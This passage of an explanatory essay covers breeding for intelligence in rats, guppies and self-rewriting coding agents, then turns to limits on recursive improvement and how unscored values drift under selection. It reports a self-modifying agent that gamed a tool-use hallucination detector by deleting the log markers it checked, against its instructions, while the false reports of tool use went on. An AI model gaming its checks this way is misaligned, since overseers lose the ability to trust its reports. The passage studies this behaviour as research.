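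It is much less clear that Tryon bred more intelligent rats. A rat's errors in his maze correlated at 0.77 with its errors in another maze of the same type, so the skill extended beyond a single maze. But Tryon's chapter also reports that other laboratories found correlations around zero between learning a maze and learning to open a problem box or follow a light. Tryon inferred that there is "no such fact as general learning ability" in rats, only many separate learning abilities.

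He tried to find out what the maze ability was. Rats that had learned the maze kept almost the same ranking when he turned off the lights, with a correlation of 0.98 in one group and 0.93 in another. The ranking also survived when he removed four units from the maze, which broke the rats' usual sequence of movements. He concluded that the bright rats were better at forming an abstract sense of direction and distance. Selection had therefore improved a cognitive ability, though a narrow one. Temperament also differed, with bright rats seeming more upset than dull ones outside the maze and less upset inside it.

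Later tests on descendants of the two lines showed that the labels could be misleading. Markowitz and Becker (1969), in *Superiority of "maze-dull" animals on visual tasks in an automated maze*, tested about 100 of them over roughly 60,000 trials. The rats had to choose between a lighted and a dark compartment, and later the rule reversed. The "dull" rats learned both the rule and its reversal faster. With food as the reward, every dull rat did better than every bright one on each recorded measure. On a simple left-or-right problem, the lines did not differ. An experimenter who had selected the original rats on the visual task might therefore have eliminated the ancestors of the maze-bright line.

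### Guppies bred for large brains

In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) selected for brain size instead of a test score. They bred guppies, which are small tropical fish, for large or small brains relative to their bodies. They set up three separate stocks of 75 breeding pairs and drew one large-brained and one small-brained line from each to check whether a result repeated. They couldn't weigh the brain of a living guppy, so they let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. According to *A larger brain confers a benefit*, a later paper on the same fish, they bred the next generation from the offspring of the top and bottom 20% of pairs.

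The large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size after two generations, as *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports. After four generations, the gap was 13.6%. For the fifth, *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a gap of about 12.5%, while *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports 15.4%, and 11.9% more neurons in the large-brained fish. The gap therefore grew by about 4.5 percentage points a generation over the first two generations and about half that over the next two. Because the two lines were bred in opposite directions, the large-brained fish's increase from their starting size was smaller than these gaps.

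The researchers never selected for learning, so any gain in it was a correlated response. Large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at learning a task involving numbers, and large-brained males did better at learning the way to a female. But in a test of 96 females in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how the fish went about learning. As with the rats, the evidence supports better performance on some tasks but doesn't establish a general rise in intelligence. Healy and Rowe disputed the inference from a larger brain to better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended it in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*.

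Larger brains also had drawbacks. The large-brained lines grew smaller guts, especially the males, and produced fewer offspring. The females grew more slowly in their first ten weeks. The large-brained lines also had weaker innate immune responses, according to *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses*. The smaller guts fit the "expensive-tissue" hypothesis that animals fuel a large brain by saving energy on other organs. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello was wary of extending the result beyond guppies, because different species may support large brains through different trade-offs.

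In the wild, having fewer offspring would weaken selection for a large brain. A breeder can override this by always choosing the same number of parents from the top of the ranking, but then fertility keeps falling unnoticed unless someone measures it. Hall advised rat breeders to maintain health and fertility throughout, partly because a sterile line ends the experiment.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

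The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for a system built on a language model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. They began with one agent that had a tool for running commands and another for viewing or overwriting whole files. The system then made 80 new agents, one per step.

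It measured the agents on two benchmarks. SWE-bench asks an agent to fix reported problems in existing Python projects, and Polyglot sets programming exercises in several languages. The starting agent solved 20.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Since the language model stayed fixed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet for SWE-bench, OpenAI's o3-mini for Polyglot), all of the improvement came from changes to the agents' own code. For example, the agents learned to replace one passage of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best. The best agent's SWE-bench score was comparable to that of the best open-source agent people had designed at the time, but below those of the best commercial agents. One run took about two weeks.

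The rule for choosing parents favours high scores without insisting on them. An agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has *n* working children receives the weight

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Among agents with no children, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as a parent as one that solves a fifth. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, it and the weaker, still childless agent are about equally likely to be chosen. The final winner on SWE-bench depended on lower-scoring agents still being chosen, because two of the steps in its ancestry lowered the score before later changes raised it.

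To limit testing, Zhang and colleagues gave longer tests only to the more promising agents. On SWE-bench, agents that scored above 40% on the first 60 tasks and ranked in the top two were tested on more tasks, for a total of 200. The extra tasks reduce the effect of luck on the top agents' scores, where a ranking mistake would matter most.

### Did the agents' ability rise with their scores?

The Polyglot results show regression to the mean. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent, which had not been selected for its score, got about 14% on both. Almost a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full benchmark. Some of the lost gain was probably luck, and some probably came from fitting those 50 tasks.

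The rest of the gain partly carried over to other conditions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%, though none of its ancestors had faced Polyglot tasks. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with the starting agent's 20.0%. The gains also depended on the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the model used in the search, the evolved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0% to 59.5%. But the code that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised the scores of two Claude models by only 1.3 and 1.2 points. Gains that small suggest that much of the Polyglot improvement was specific to o3-mini, although Zhang and colleagues count them as evidence that the improvements generalise.

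In a separate experiment, the system found a way to game its score. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool when it hadn't, and Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve agents that did this less. A detector checked for these false reports using certain markers in the agents' logs. One agent got the perfect score of 2.0 after two rounds of changes by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the false reports continued. Another agent reduced them honestly but ranked lower, with a score of 1.67. Gaming was more common when the agents could see the code that checked them, but in this case the code was hidden.

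### Separating selection from good mutations

Zhang and colleagues ran three reduced versions of their system that help show how much of the rise came from the repairs the language model proposed and how much came from choosing among the results.

| Version | Which agent becomes a parent | Which agent does the rewriting | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | – | – | 20.0% | 14.0% |
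| No archive | The latest one that works | The parent itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed rewriter | Any, weighted towards high scores | The starting agent | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy | Always the highest scorer | The parent itself | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | Any, weighted towards high scores | The parent itself | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The version without an archive only requires that an agent still works, so it shows what the mutations achieve almost without selection. It gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot, so good proposals were not enough in this system. In the arithmetic market, by contrast, unselected rewriting produced about half of the rise. The tasks may explain the difference, because a longer prompt that asks for careful working rarely makes multiplication worse, while a faulty change to an agent's code can damage everything built on it.

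The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of selection by score, because removing the archive leaves only one line of descent and so also removes the variety of agents. A stricter control would keep the archive and pick parents at random, as the neutral version of the market did.

The greedy version, which never built on weaker agents, is the closest to selecting purely by intelligence rank. It achieved about two-thirds of the full gain on SWE-bench, so here too the strictest selection did not produce the largest rise.

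Improving the rewriter mattered as well. When the starting agent did all the rewriting, early gains tapered off and the SWE-bench score reached 39.0%. Only 32.5% of the new agents in that version could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. In the full system, selection for coding skill also made the mutations better, because rewriting an agent is a coding task. The breeder's equation leaves out this effect because it treats the average effect of a mutation as fixed.

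In Lamarckian inheritance, offspring inherit what their parents have learned. Thomsen and Rasmussen compared it with Darwinian selection in a simulation where agents had to match a string of bits to gather resources and reproduce. Agents that passed on what they had learned improved fastest when learning required few resources, but the Darwinian agents, which did not learn, did better when it required many. The advantage of an intelligent mutator therefore depends on the resources it needs, and the two-week runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine suggest that these were considerable in 2025.

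### Successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine

Later systems have mostly changed how they choose parents or how rewriting works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the success of all of an agent's descendants. This measure is called "clade-level metaproductivity", after the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. It addresses the weakness that kept the greedy version from gaining the last ten points, which is that an agent's own score can be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

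Animal breeders had met the same problem. Hall describes an experiment by Rundquist, who bred rats for how much they ran in a revolving drum. For the first four generations, Rundquist chose the most and least active rats without regard to their parents, and the lines did not separate. In the fourth generation, males of the active line averaged 143,000 turns in 15 days and males of the inactive line averaged 129,000. Rundquist then bred within each line, and two generations later the averages were 178,000 and 22,000. Hall concluded that breeders should choose within families that have already shown the trait.

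Hyperagents, a 2026 system, allows the rewriting procedure itself to be revised. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set the method for diagnosing failures and the rules for keeping the archive and choosing parents, and these stayed fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents improved performance across several domains, which would extend the method beyond the coding tasks on which Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it. But when the agents, the mutations and the method of producing mutations all change together, a rise in the score no longer shows how much selection contributed. Measuring that contribution requires control runs like those in the table.

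## Can selection carry a line of AIs to any level of intelligence?

Tryon's rats stopped diverging after seven generations, but biological evolution went on for about four billion years and produced human intelligence. Several writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, infer from this that people can produce human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two versions of the argument. The general version is that a blind process found a design for intelligence, so the problem can't be extremely hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method. The narrower version is that once computers can carry out as much selection as evolution did, artificial evolution should produce human-level intelligence.

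Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. The narrower one also needs enough computing power.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons to estimate how much computing it would take to repeat the evolution of nervous systems, because testing each animal's fitness would mean simulating its brain. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 10⁵ neurons, as a fruit fly does, they have 10²⁴ in total. Multiplying by ten to include all other animals gives 10²⁵. Nervous systems have existed for a little less than a billion years, so a computer would have to run 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed to repeat that history in one year.

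Simulating one neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), depending on how detailed the simulation is. Shulman and Bostrom put the total at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, although their own inputs make the lower end 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, and computing power was then growing tenfold about every 6.7 years. After a century at that pace, computers would reach 10³¹ FLOPS, a thousand times too slow for even the least demanding simulation.

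A breeder could avoid much of this work. Natural selection also acted on many other traits, and the drawbacks of larger brains, like those in the guppies, often kept intelligence from rising. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Intelligence-ranked selection acts only on the test score, and a well-chosen test might need far less computation than an animal's whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought a breeder could need 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did, and saw no good way to narrow that range.

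The estimate matters less today. Developers have built very capable AI by gradient descent without rerunning evolution, which supports the general version of the argument more than the version about selection. Breeders now start with trained language models, so they need to know how hard the remaining steps are. The history of life gives only indirect evidence about that.

### Only successful planets have observers

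Even if intelligence evolved on just one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, every civilisation would find that it had evolved on its own planet, because there would be nobody on the other planets to notice that it hadn't. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It means that human existence may not show that intelligence evolves easily.

How strongly our existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers like themselves exist. If intelligence evolves on most planets with life, there are about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many such observers as there would be if it evolved only by extreme luck, so the assumption overwhelmingly favours the view that it evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom point out that hardly any evidence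 could then count against that view. Under the same assumption, anyone who sees even the slightest chance that infinitely many observers like us exist would have to be certain that they do.

Under the main alternative, the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all observers of their kind. Every evolved observer finds that evolution produced intelligence in its own case, so this success alone doesn't show how likely that outcome was. The evidence has to come from the details of the fossil record.

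One such detail is that some abilities evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have good memories and use tools. So do crows and elephants. Humans could have existed to ask this question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, so octopuses are evidence that selection can get from a simple nervous system to complex learning without extraordinary luck. They don't show whether features the common ancestor already had, such as neurons, were easy to evolve, or that the last step to human-level intelligence is easy. No other living species has taken that step, though humans may have prevented it by occupying the niche first.

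Timing provides more evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence depended on a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to opening several locks by random guessing within an hour, when we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that takes ten hours on average opens about as quickly as one that takes a million years, because any longer wait would have meant failure. The time left at the end is also about as long as each hard lock typically took, so the number of hard steps is roughly the time taken divided by the time remaining. Intelligence took about 4.4 billion years to appear on Earth, and if one billion habitable years remain, that makes four or five steps.

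*Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere* (2024) estimates that land plants could survive for up to 1.86 billion more years, partly because some tolerate more heat than earlier studies assumed. This lowers the estimated number of hard steps to between two and three. Under Carter's model, the share of successful planets on which intelligence appears by time *t* is (*t*/τ)ⁿ, where τ is the habitable period and *n* the number of steps. With seven steps and 1.1 billion years remaining, intelligence would appear as early as it did on Earth on 21% of successful planets. With 1.86 billion years remaining, the share drops to about 8%.

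Intelligence could still be rare if evolving it took only a few hard steps, since a single step can be arbitrarily improbable. But with so few hard steps, evolution didn't need luck at hundreds of separate points. Ordinary selection must have been enough between them, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step occurred in the six million years since human and chimpanzee ancestors separated.

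There may have been no hard steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that events that seem to have happened once may have happened repeatedly, with the other lineages dying out or losing to whichever came first. For example, biologists long thought that only the ancestors of plants had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. *Paulinella* has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them, for instance by accumulating oxygen. Mills and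 colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and don't claim to have refuted it.

If they are right, this is a good precedent for breeders, who can set up a suitable environment from the start. But it is a precedent only for reaching human-level intelligence. Whether a line of AIs could keep getting more intelligent without limit is a mathematical question, and two simplified models lead to opposite conclusions.

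### A ladder of programs

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, measures an AI's intelligence by the largest ordinal numbers it can name. Ordinals continue counting past the whole numbers. After 0, 1, 2 and all the rest comes ω, the first infinite ordinal, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander names them with programs that print other programs:

- `End` stops without printing anything. It has the value 0.
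- `Print('End')` prints the program above and stops. It has the value 1.
- `Print('Print('End')')` prints the program with value 1. It has the value 2.
- A looping program prints `End`, then `Print('End')`, then `Print('Print('End')')`, and continues for ever. The programs it prints have the values 0, 1, 2 and so on, so its own value is ω.
- A program that prints the looping program and stops has the value ω + 1.

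Starting from `End`, a program counts as a notation if everything it prints is a notation. Its value is the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every program it prints.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) continues the list. Anyone can go on to ω + 3 and ω + 4 by adding another `Print`. Getting to ω·2 requires noticing the pattern and writing a loop that starts from the program for ω. Getting to ω² requires noticing the pattern among such loops and automating that too. Alexander conjectures that each of these leaps takes more intelligence than the one before.

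An AI's level is then the smallest ordinal greater than the value of every notation that the AI knows to be a notation. In the idealised sense used here, an AI knows a fact if it would eventually list it when told to spend eternity listing what it knows, and it also knows everything that follows logically. An AI is truthful if it knows only true things. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up rewards, this one doesn't require the AI to act.

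On this scale, a line of AIs can improve forever without reaching every level. For example, a line that moves through levels 1, 2, 3 and so on never reaches ω. Alexander imagines a master agent that forever designs better and better agents but keeps all of them less intelligent than itself.

### Why a truthful parent outranks its child

Suppose that a truthful AI, X, creates a truthful AI, Y, and that X knows Y's code and also knows that Y is truthful. Alexander proves that X has the higher level:

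1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing the notations it knows. Since Y is itself a program, some program P prints exactly that list.
2. X knows Y's code, so X can write P. It only has to paste the code into a general program that simulates an AI obeying this order.
3. X knows that Y is truthful, so X knows that the list contains only genuine notations.
4. A program that prints only notations is itself a notation, so X knows that P is a notation.
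5. P's value is the smallest ordinal greater than everything on Y's list, which is Y's level.
6. X's level is greater than the value of every notation X knows, including P. It is therefore greater than Y's level.

For example, if Y knows a notation for every whole number and no others, its level is ω. X knows P, whose value is ω, so X's level is at least ω + 1.

If every parent in a line knows its child in this way, the level falls in every generation. Ordinals cannot keep falling for ever, so the line must end. For example, the next step down from ω has to be a whole number, and if that number is a million, at most a million further steps are possible. Alexander named the result after the Knight–Darwin Law, the biological principle that no organism fertilises itself for an unlimited number of generations without an occasional cross with another individual.

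The theorem does not determine when a line ends. A line that starts at ω can last for any finite number of generations, depending on how far the first step drops. Meanwhile, the children may become faster and better at practical problems, because the measure doesn't include speed. A breeder who tested only practical skills could see scores rise while the levels fell.

Alexander says this measures one kind of intelligence, which might better be called a level of mathematical knowledge, and accepts that an AI could solve problems well and still be poor at ordinals. An advantage of the measure is that no AI can climb the whole ladder, since no program can list all the notations. The 2019 paper also shows, without relying on the measure, that there is no endless sequence of AIs in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next.

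X only reasons about Y's code and never runs it, so the proof doesn't require X to have enough computing power to simulate a much faster Y.

### Why the theorem does not stop a breeder

A breeder's simplest step is to copy an agent exactly, and the copy has the same level as its parent. Alexander explains why this doesn't contradict the theorem. A result related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems shows that an idealised truthful AI cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness, so an AI that knows its own code can print a copy but can't know that the copy is truthful.

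Random mutation alone does not avoid the theorem. If a parent picks its child at random from several candidates and knows that the child will be truthful, it must know that every candidate is truthful, so every candidate ranks below the parent.

A child can have a higher level than its parent when the parent doesn't know whether the child is truthful. Suppose a notation *q* has a value at least as high as the parent's level. The parent can't know that *q* is a notation, because if it did, its level would be higher. Suppose also that a mutation gives the child everything its parent knows, plus the statement that *q* is a notation. The statement is true, so the child is truthful, and its level is higher than its parent's. Most such mutations would add a falsehood, and the parent couldn't tell the true additions from the false ones. But a breeder who could identify the mutations that add true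 statements would raise the line's level repeatedly.

In practice, people who breed AI agents select on scores and don't require proof that the offspring are truthful. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents made false reports of tool use, so they were not truthful in Alexander's sense. The theorem applies to more cautious lineages, in which each parent proves that its child is sound before releasing it. On its own, such a parent can fully prove the soundness only of children that rank below it.

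Children can also learn from the world after their creation. Alexander answers that a child will have made only finitely many observations at any given time, so a parent told all of them would again rank higher. This reply is weaker than the theorem because it compares the child with a better-informed version of its parent, and the child may still outrank the parent that actually created it.

The theorem need not apply to two parents, even if they insist on truthfulness. Each writes part of the child's code and keeps that part secret from the other. If they trust each other, both can trust the child, but neither knows its full code, so the proof fails at the second step. However, if both parents come from a single ancestor that knew their code and truthfulness well enough to work out the child's, the child ranks below that ancestor, though possibly above its parents. Alexander concludes that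 people who want robust AIs might create a wide variety of them, so that they can produce offspring together, while people who fear losing control might create only one, or keep different AIs strictly apart.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

By contrast, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010) describes a model in which a line of programs improves for ever. The model has one program at a time, which calculates a whole number, and the program's fitness is the size of that number. A random mutation changes the program. If the mutant calculates a larger number, it replaces its parent, and otherwise it disappears.

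A mutation can be any program that takes the old program as input and produces a new one. A mutation that is *K* bits long has probability 2⁻ᴷ, so shorter mutations are more likely, though not necessarily useful. Chaitin's *Conceptual Complexity and Algorithmic Information* gives the example of reversing every bit, a very likely mutation that would probably wreck the program.

Progress is measurable because there is a largest number that a program of at most *N* bits can name. Computer scientists call it the Busy Beaver number, BB(*N*), and it grows faster than anything a program can calculate. Chaitin compared three ways of reaching it. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they require these numbers of mutations:

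| Method | Mutations needed | *N* = 10 | *N* = 50 | *N* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2ᴺ | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |
| Random mutation with selection | *N*² | 100 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Ideal design | *N* | 10 | 50 | 100 |

Exhaustive search waits for one mutation that ignores the current program and writes the best *N*-bit program from scratch. Its probability is about 2⁻ᴺ.

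The other two methods build up a number called Ω, the probability that a program with randomly chosen bits eventually stops. Anyone who knows the first *N* binary digits of Ω can work out which programs of up to *N* bits stop, and so name a number about as large as BB(*N*). Each of Chaitin's programs contains an estimate of Ω that is slightly too low, and the closer the estimate, the larger the number it produces. The useful mutations add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to the estimate. If the result is larger than Ω, the mutant never stops and selection rejects it.

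An ideal designer tries these mutations in order and gains one correct digit each time, which takes *N* attempts. With random mutation, the *k*-th mutation turns up about once in every *k* attempts, apart from a logarithmic factor. Waiting for each in turn takes about 1 + 2 + … + *N* attempts, or roughly *N*²/2. Other mutations in between do no harm because selection keeps only larger numbers. Selection is so much faster than exhaustive search because the current program stores the digits found so far. Chaitin has not proved that selection must be slower than ideal design.

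### The oracle

Nobody can run Chaitin's model, because it needs an oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly predicts whether a program will finish. No real program can always do this, a limit known as the halting problem. A mutant still running after a year may be about to name an enormous number, or it may run for ever. The model needs the oracle both to discard mutations that never finish and to compare the fitness of programs. Each answer reveals one digit of Ω. The digits follow no pattern that a shorter program could exploit, so the line can't get them any other way. The mutations determine which questions the oracle answers, but all the new knowledge comes from the answers.

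The rise is unlimited only with the oracle. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) confirms that running the system would require a solution to the halting problem. *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) cites a more general proof that, under one formal definition, no decidable system with computable dynamics can evolve in an open-ended way.

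Other parts of the model do work on real computers. The 2017 paper tested mutations that favour simple programs over complex ones, and *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) reports that these mutations produced faster adaptation than uniformly random changes. In the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, very simple programs undergo random mutations, and a mutation survives if the program still halts and runs for at least as long as before. Almost every sequence of mutations made progress, and some produced programs that ran for several hundred steps. But on a real computer, an experimenter must eventually stop a run that hasn't halted, and that time limit also caps the score.

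The two models give different results because they differ in who certifies the offspring. In Alexander's theorem, the parent certifies them, and it can't certify anything above its own level. In Chaitin's model, an infallible judge outside the line certifies them. A human breeder is also outside the line but is fallible, so how far the line can advance depends on how long the breeder can keep devising tests that distinguish real improvements from false ones.

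Chaitin also considered a version in which programs compete to name large ordinals, the skill Alexander measures. This version needs an even more powerful oracle to recognise which programs name ordinals and which of two ordinals is larger. Even with this oracle, Chaitin could prove only that the line would rise as fast as exhaustive search, and he suspected that selection might not accumulate progress at all in this version.

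## What happens to values that the ranking does not score?

Philosophers disagree about whether intelligence determines an agent's values. If it did, a breeder could rank agents by intelligence alone and know which values would follow. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act; an agent also needs a desire, and knowledge doesn't settle which desires it has. Immanuel Kant held that reason itself demands moral conduct, so a fully rational agent would also be fully moral. If Kant was right and more intelligent agents are also more rational, selection for intelligence should make each generation more moral than the last.

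### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, takes a view close to Hume's. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, an extremely intelligent AI could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. The thesis gets its name from picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

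There are a few exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be less intelligent probably won't stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still plan brilliantly and so be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom answers Kant's followers in the same way, arguing that even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly without being able to understand them. A 2015 post on Oxford University Press's blog adds that a machine might be highly effective at getting results without having conscious goals or plans, in which case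 Kant's argument wouldn't apply to it.

*Against Coercion* (2026) defends the opposing view, arguing that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is a decent chance that humans and AIs will come to agree on them. People who select AI agents for intelligence might not welcome this, because an AI that discovered the true morality would follow it whether or not its designers wanted it to.

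Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence" applies when agents are selected by an intelligence ranking. Tests like Legg and Hutter's score agents on how well they achieve goals, so an agent with no understanding of morality does not score lower unless the test happens to require such an understanding.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values and human knowledge from the same texts. Asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", a model will almost certainly write something like "morally wrong", because people do. Heylighen also thinks that any intelligence needs such built-in values. There are about 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 words, and no computer could assess them all against a single goal. A model narrows the search to plausible continuations, and human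 values help determine which ones are plausible.

This is a good reason to expect a population of language-model agents to start out with fairly human values, but a much weaker reason to expect them to keep those values under selection. Human writing is also full of deceit and cruelty, and a change of prompt can make a model produce more of either. Heylighen himself warns that the harder a developer pushes a model to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes. Ranking agents by a test score for many generations pushes them to maximise that score.

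### Possible agents and inherited traits

Even if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is right, a breeder can't use it to predict what will happen to the agents' values, because it covers all possible agents and selection works only on the few that exist. Suppose the founders are ten capable, ruthless agents and ten less capable, kind ones. Copying the top scorers will fill the population with ruthless agents, at least until a mutation produces a higher scorer. Capable, kind agents are possible, but this population has none to copy. If the more capable founders had been the kind ones, the same test would have filled the population with kind agents.

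Bostrom notes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and doesn't imply that any particular combination would be easy to build. He also lists inheritance as one way to predict what an AI will want. A digital copy of a person's brain might keep some of that person's motives even after engineers made it far more intelligent, although the copying or the enhancement could easily corrupt them.

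The source of selection matters too. Natural selection favoured animals that left more offspring, which gave them no particular reason to defer to other species, and AIs that evolved in the same way would have none either. A breeder can do better by choosing which behaviour gets an agent copied. But a breeder who looks only at test scores does not select for values directly, and they can still change through drift, hitchhiking or correlated response.

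### Drift

Suppose that 100 agents each have an intelligence score and a friendliness score, which measures their disposition to benefit humans. Friendliness has a standard deviation of 10 points and a heritability of 0.5. The breeder copies the 20 most intelligent agents five times each and deletes the originals, without ever looking at friendliness.

If friendliness is unrelated to intelligence, those 20 parents are a random sample with respect to friendliness. On average, they will be a little more or less friendly than the whole population, and their copies will inherit part of the difference. This typically moves the next generation's average friendliness up or down by about 1.4 points. The typical change is only 0.14 points in a population of 10,000 with 2,000 parents, but 3.2 points in a population of 20 with four parents.

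Drift has no preferred direction, but its effects accumulate. If mutation keeps renewing the variation, a hundred generations move the average about ten times as far as one generation. In the population of 100 agents, that would be 14 points. Harsher selection also speeds up drift, because fewer agents become parents.

Drift can make a trait universal as well. When selection does not depend on a trait and copying is exact, the chance that every agent ends up with the trait equals the share of agents that had it at the start. If one of twenty honest-looking agents is deceitful, it has a 5% chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population, even if deceit never raises its score.

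Intelligent agents might resist some of this drift in values. Bostrom argues that almost any agent has a reason to keep its final goals unchanged, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. An agent that writes its own successor's code might therefore try to pass its values on intact. That would reduce mutations in values, but chance would still affect which lineages survive, and the agent would preserve its bad values as reliably as its good ones.

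### Hitchhiking

A breeder who copies an agent for its intelligence also copies everything else about it. *Ecological and Evolutionary Processes Shaping Viral Genetic Diversity* describes the same effect in viruses, called genetic hitchhiking. When a useful mutation spreads, other variants near it on the same genome spread too, including ones that do nothing useful.

In sexual species, recombination shuffles the genes of two parents and gradually separates a useful mutation from the other genes inherited with it. AI agents usually have one parent, so traits inherited alongside a useful one remain until a later mutation removes them. Suppose one founder's prompt contains an excellent method for checking answers and also a line that treats users' privacy as unimportant. If the checking method helps that founder's descendants take over, the whole population may end up careless about privacy.

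Yeast experiments give some idea of how often hitchhiking mutations do harm. *Spontaneous single-nucleotide substitutions and microsatellite mutations have distinct distributions of fitness effects* reports that, in yeast reproducing asexually, about 80% of these mutations had no detectable effect on growth and only about 3% were significantly harmful. In another experiment, asexual lines ended up less fit than sexual ones, and the researchers attributed this to harmful hitchhikers. The two findings may be compatible, because many mutations could each do too little harm to measure and still add up.

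This is only partly reassuring for a breeder of AIs. In these experiments, a "harmful" mutation is one that slows the yeast's growth, and selection tends to remove mutations that slow it a lot. A change that makes an agent less friendly may not affect its test score, in which case selection won't remove it, even if it matters a lot to people.

Hitchhiking doesn't favour good or bad values in general, so if a breeder repeated the experiment with new founders, the winners would happen to have different values. A breeder can therefore recognise hitchhiking by running several populations with different founders side by side. If friendliness rises in some and falls in others, drift and hitchhiking are enough to explain the changes. If it moves the same way in every population, there is a more systematic cause.

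### Correlated response

The systematic effect is correlated response, which shifts friendliness if agents inherit it together with intelligence. Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, derives a formula for the size of the shift, which extends the breeder's equation to a trait that nobody selects:

$$CR_y = i\,h_x\,h_y\,r_A\,\sigma_y$$

- CR_y is the correlated response, the change in the average of the unscored trait *y* over one generation.
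- i is the selection intensity on the scored trait *x*.
- h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r_A is the genetic correlation, from −1 to 1, between the inherited parts of the two traits.
- σ_y is the standard deviation of the unscored trait.

The earlier breeder selects with an intensity of 1.4, which raises intelligence by 7 points a generation. Suppose friendliness has the same heritability of 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 10 points. If the genetic correlation between intelligence and friendliness is −0.3, friendliness changes by 1.4 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × 10 = −2.1 points a generation. If the correlation is +0.3, friendliness rises by 2.1 points, and if it is 0, friendliness changes only through drift.

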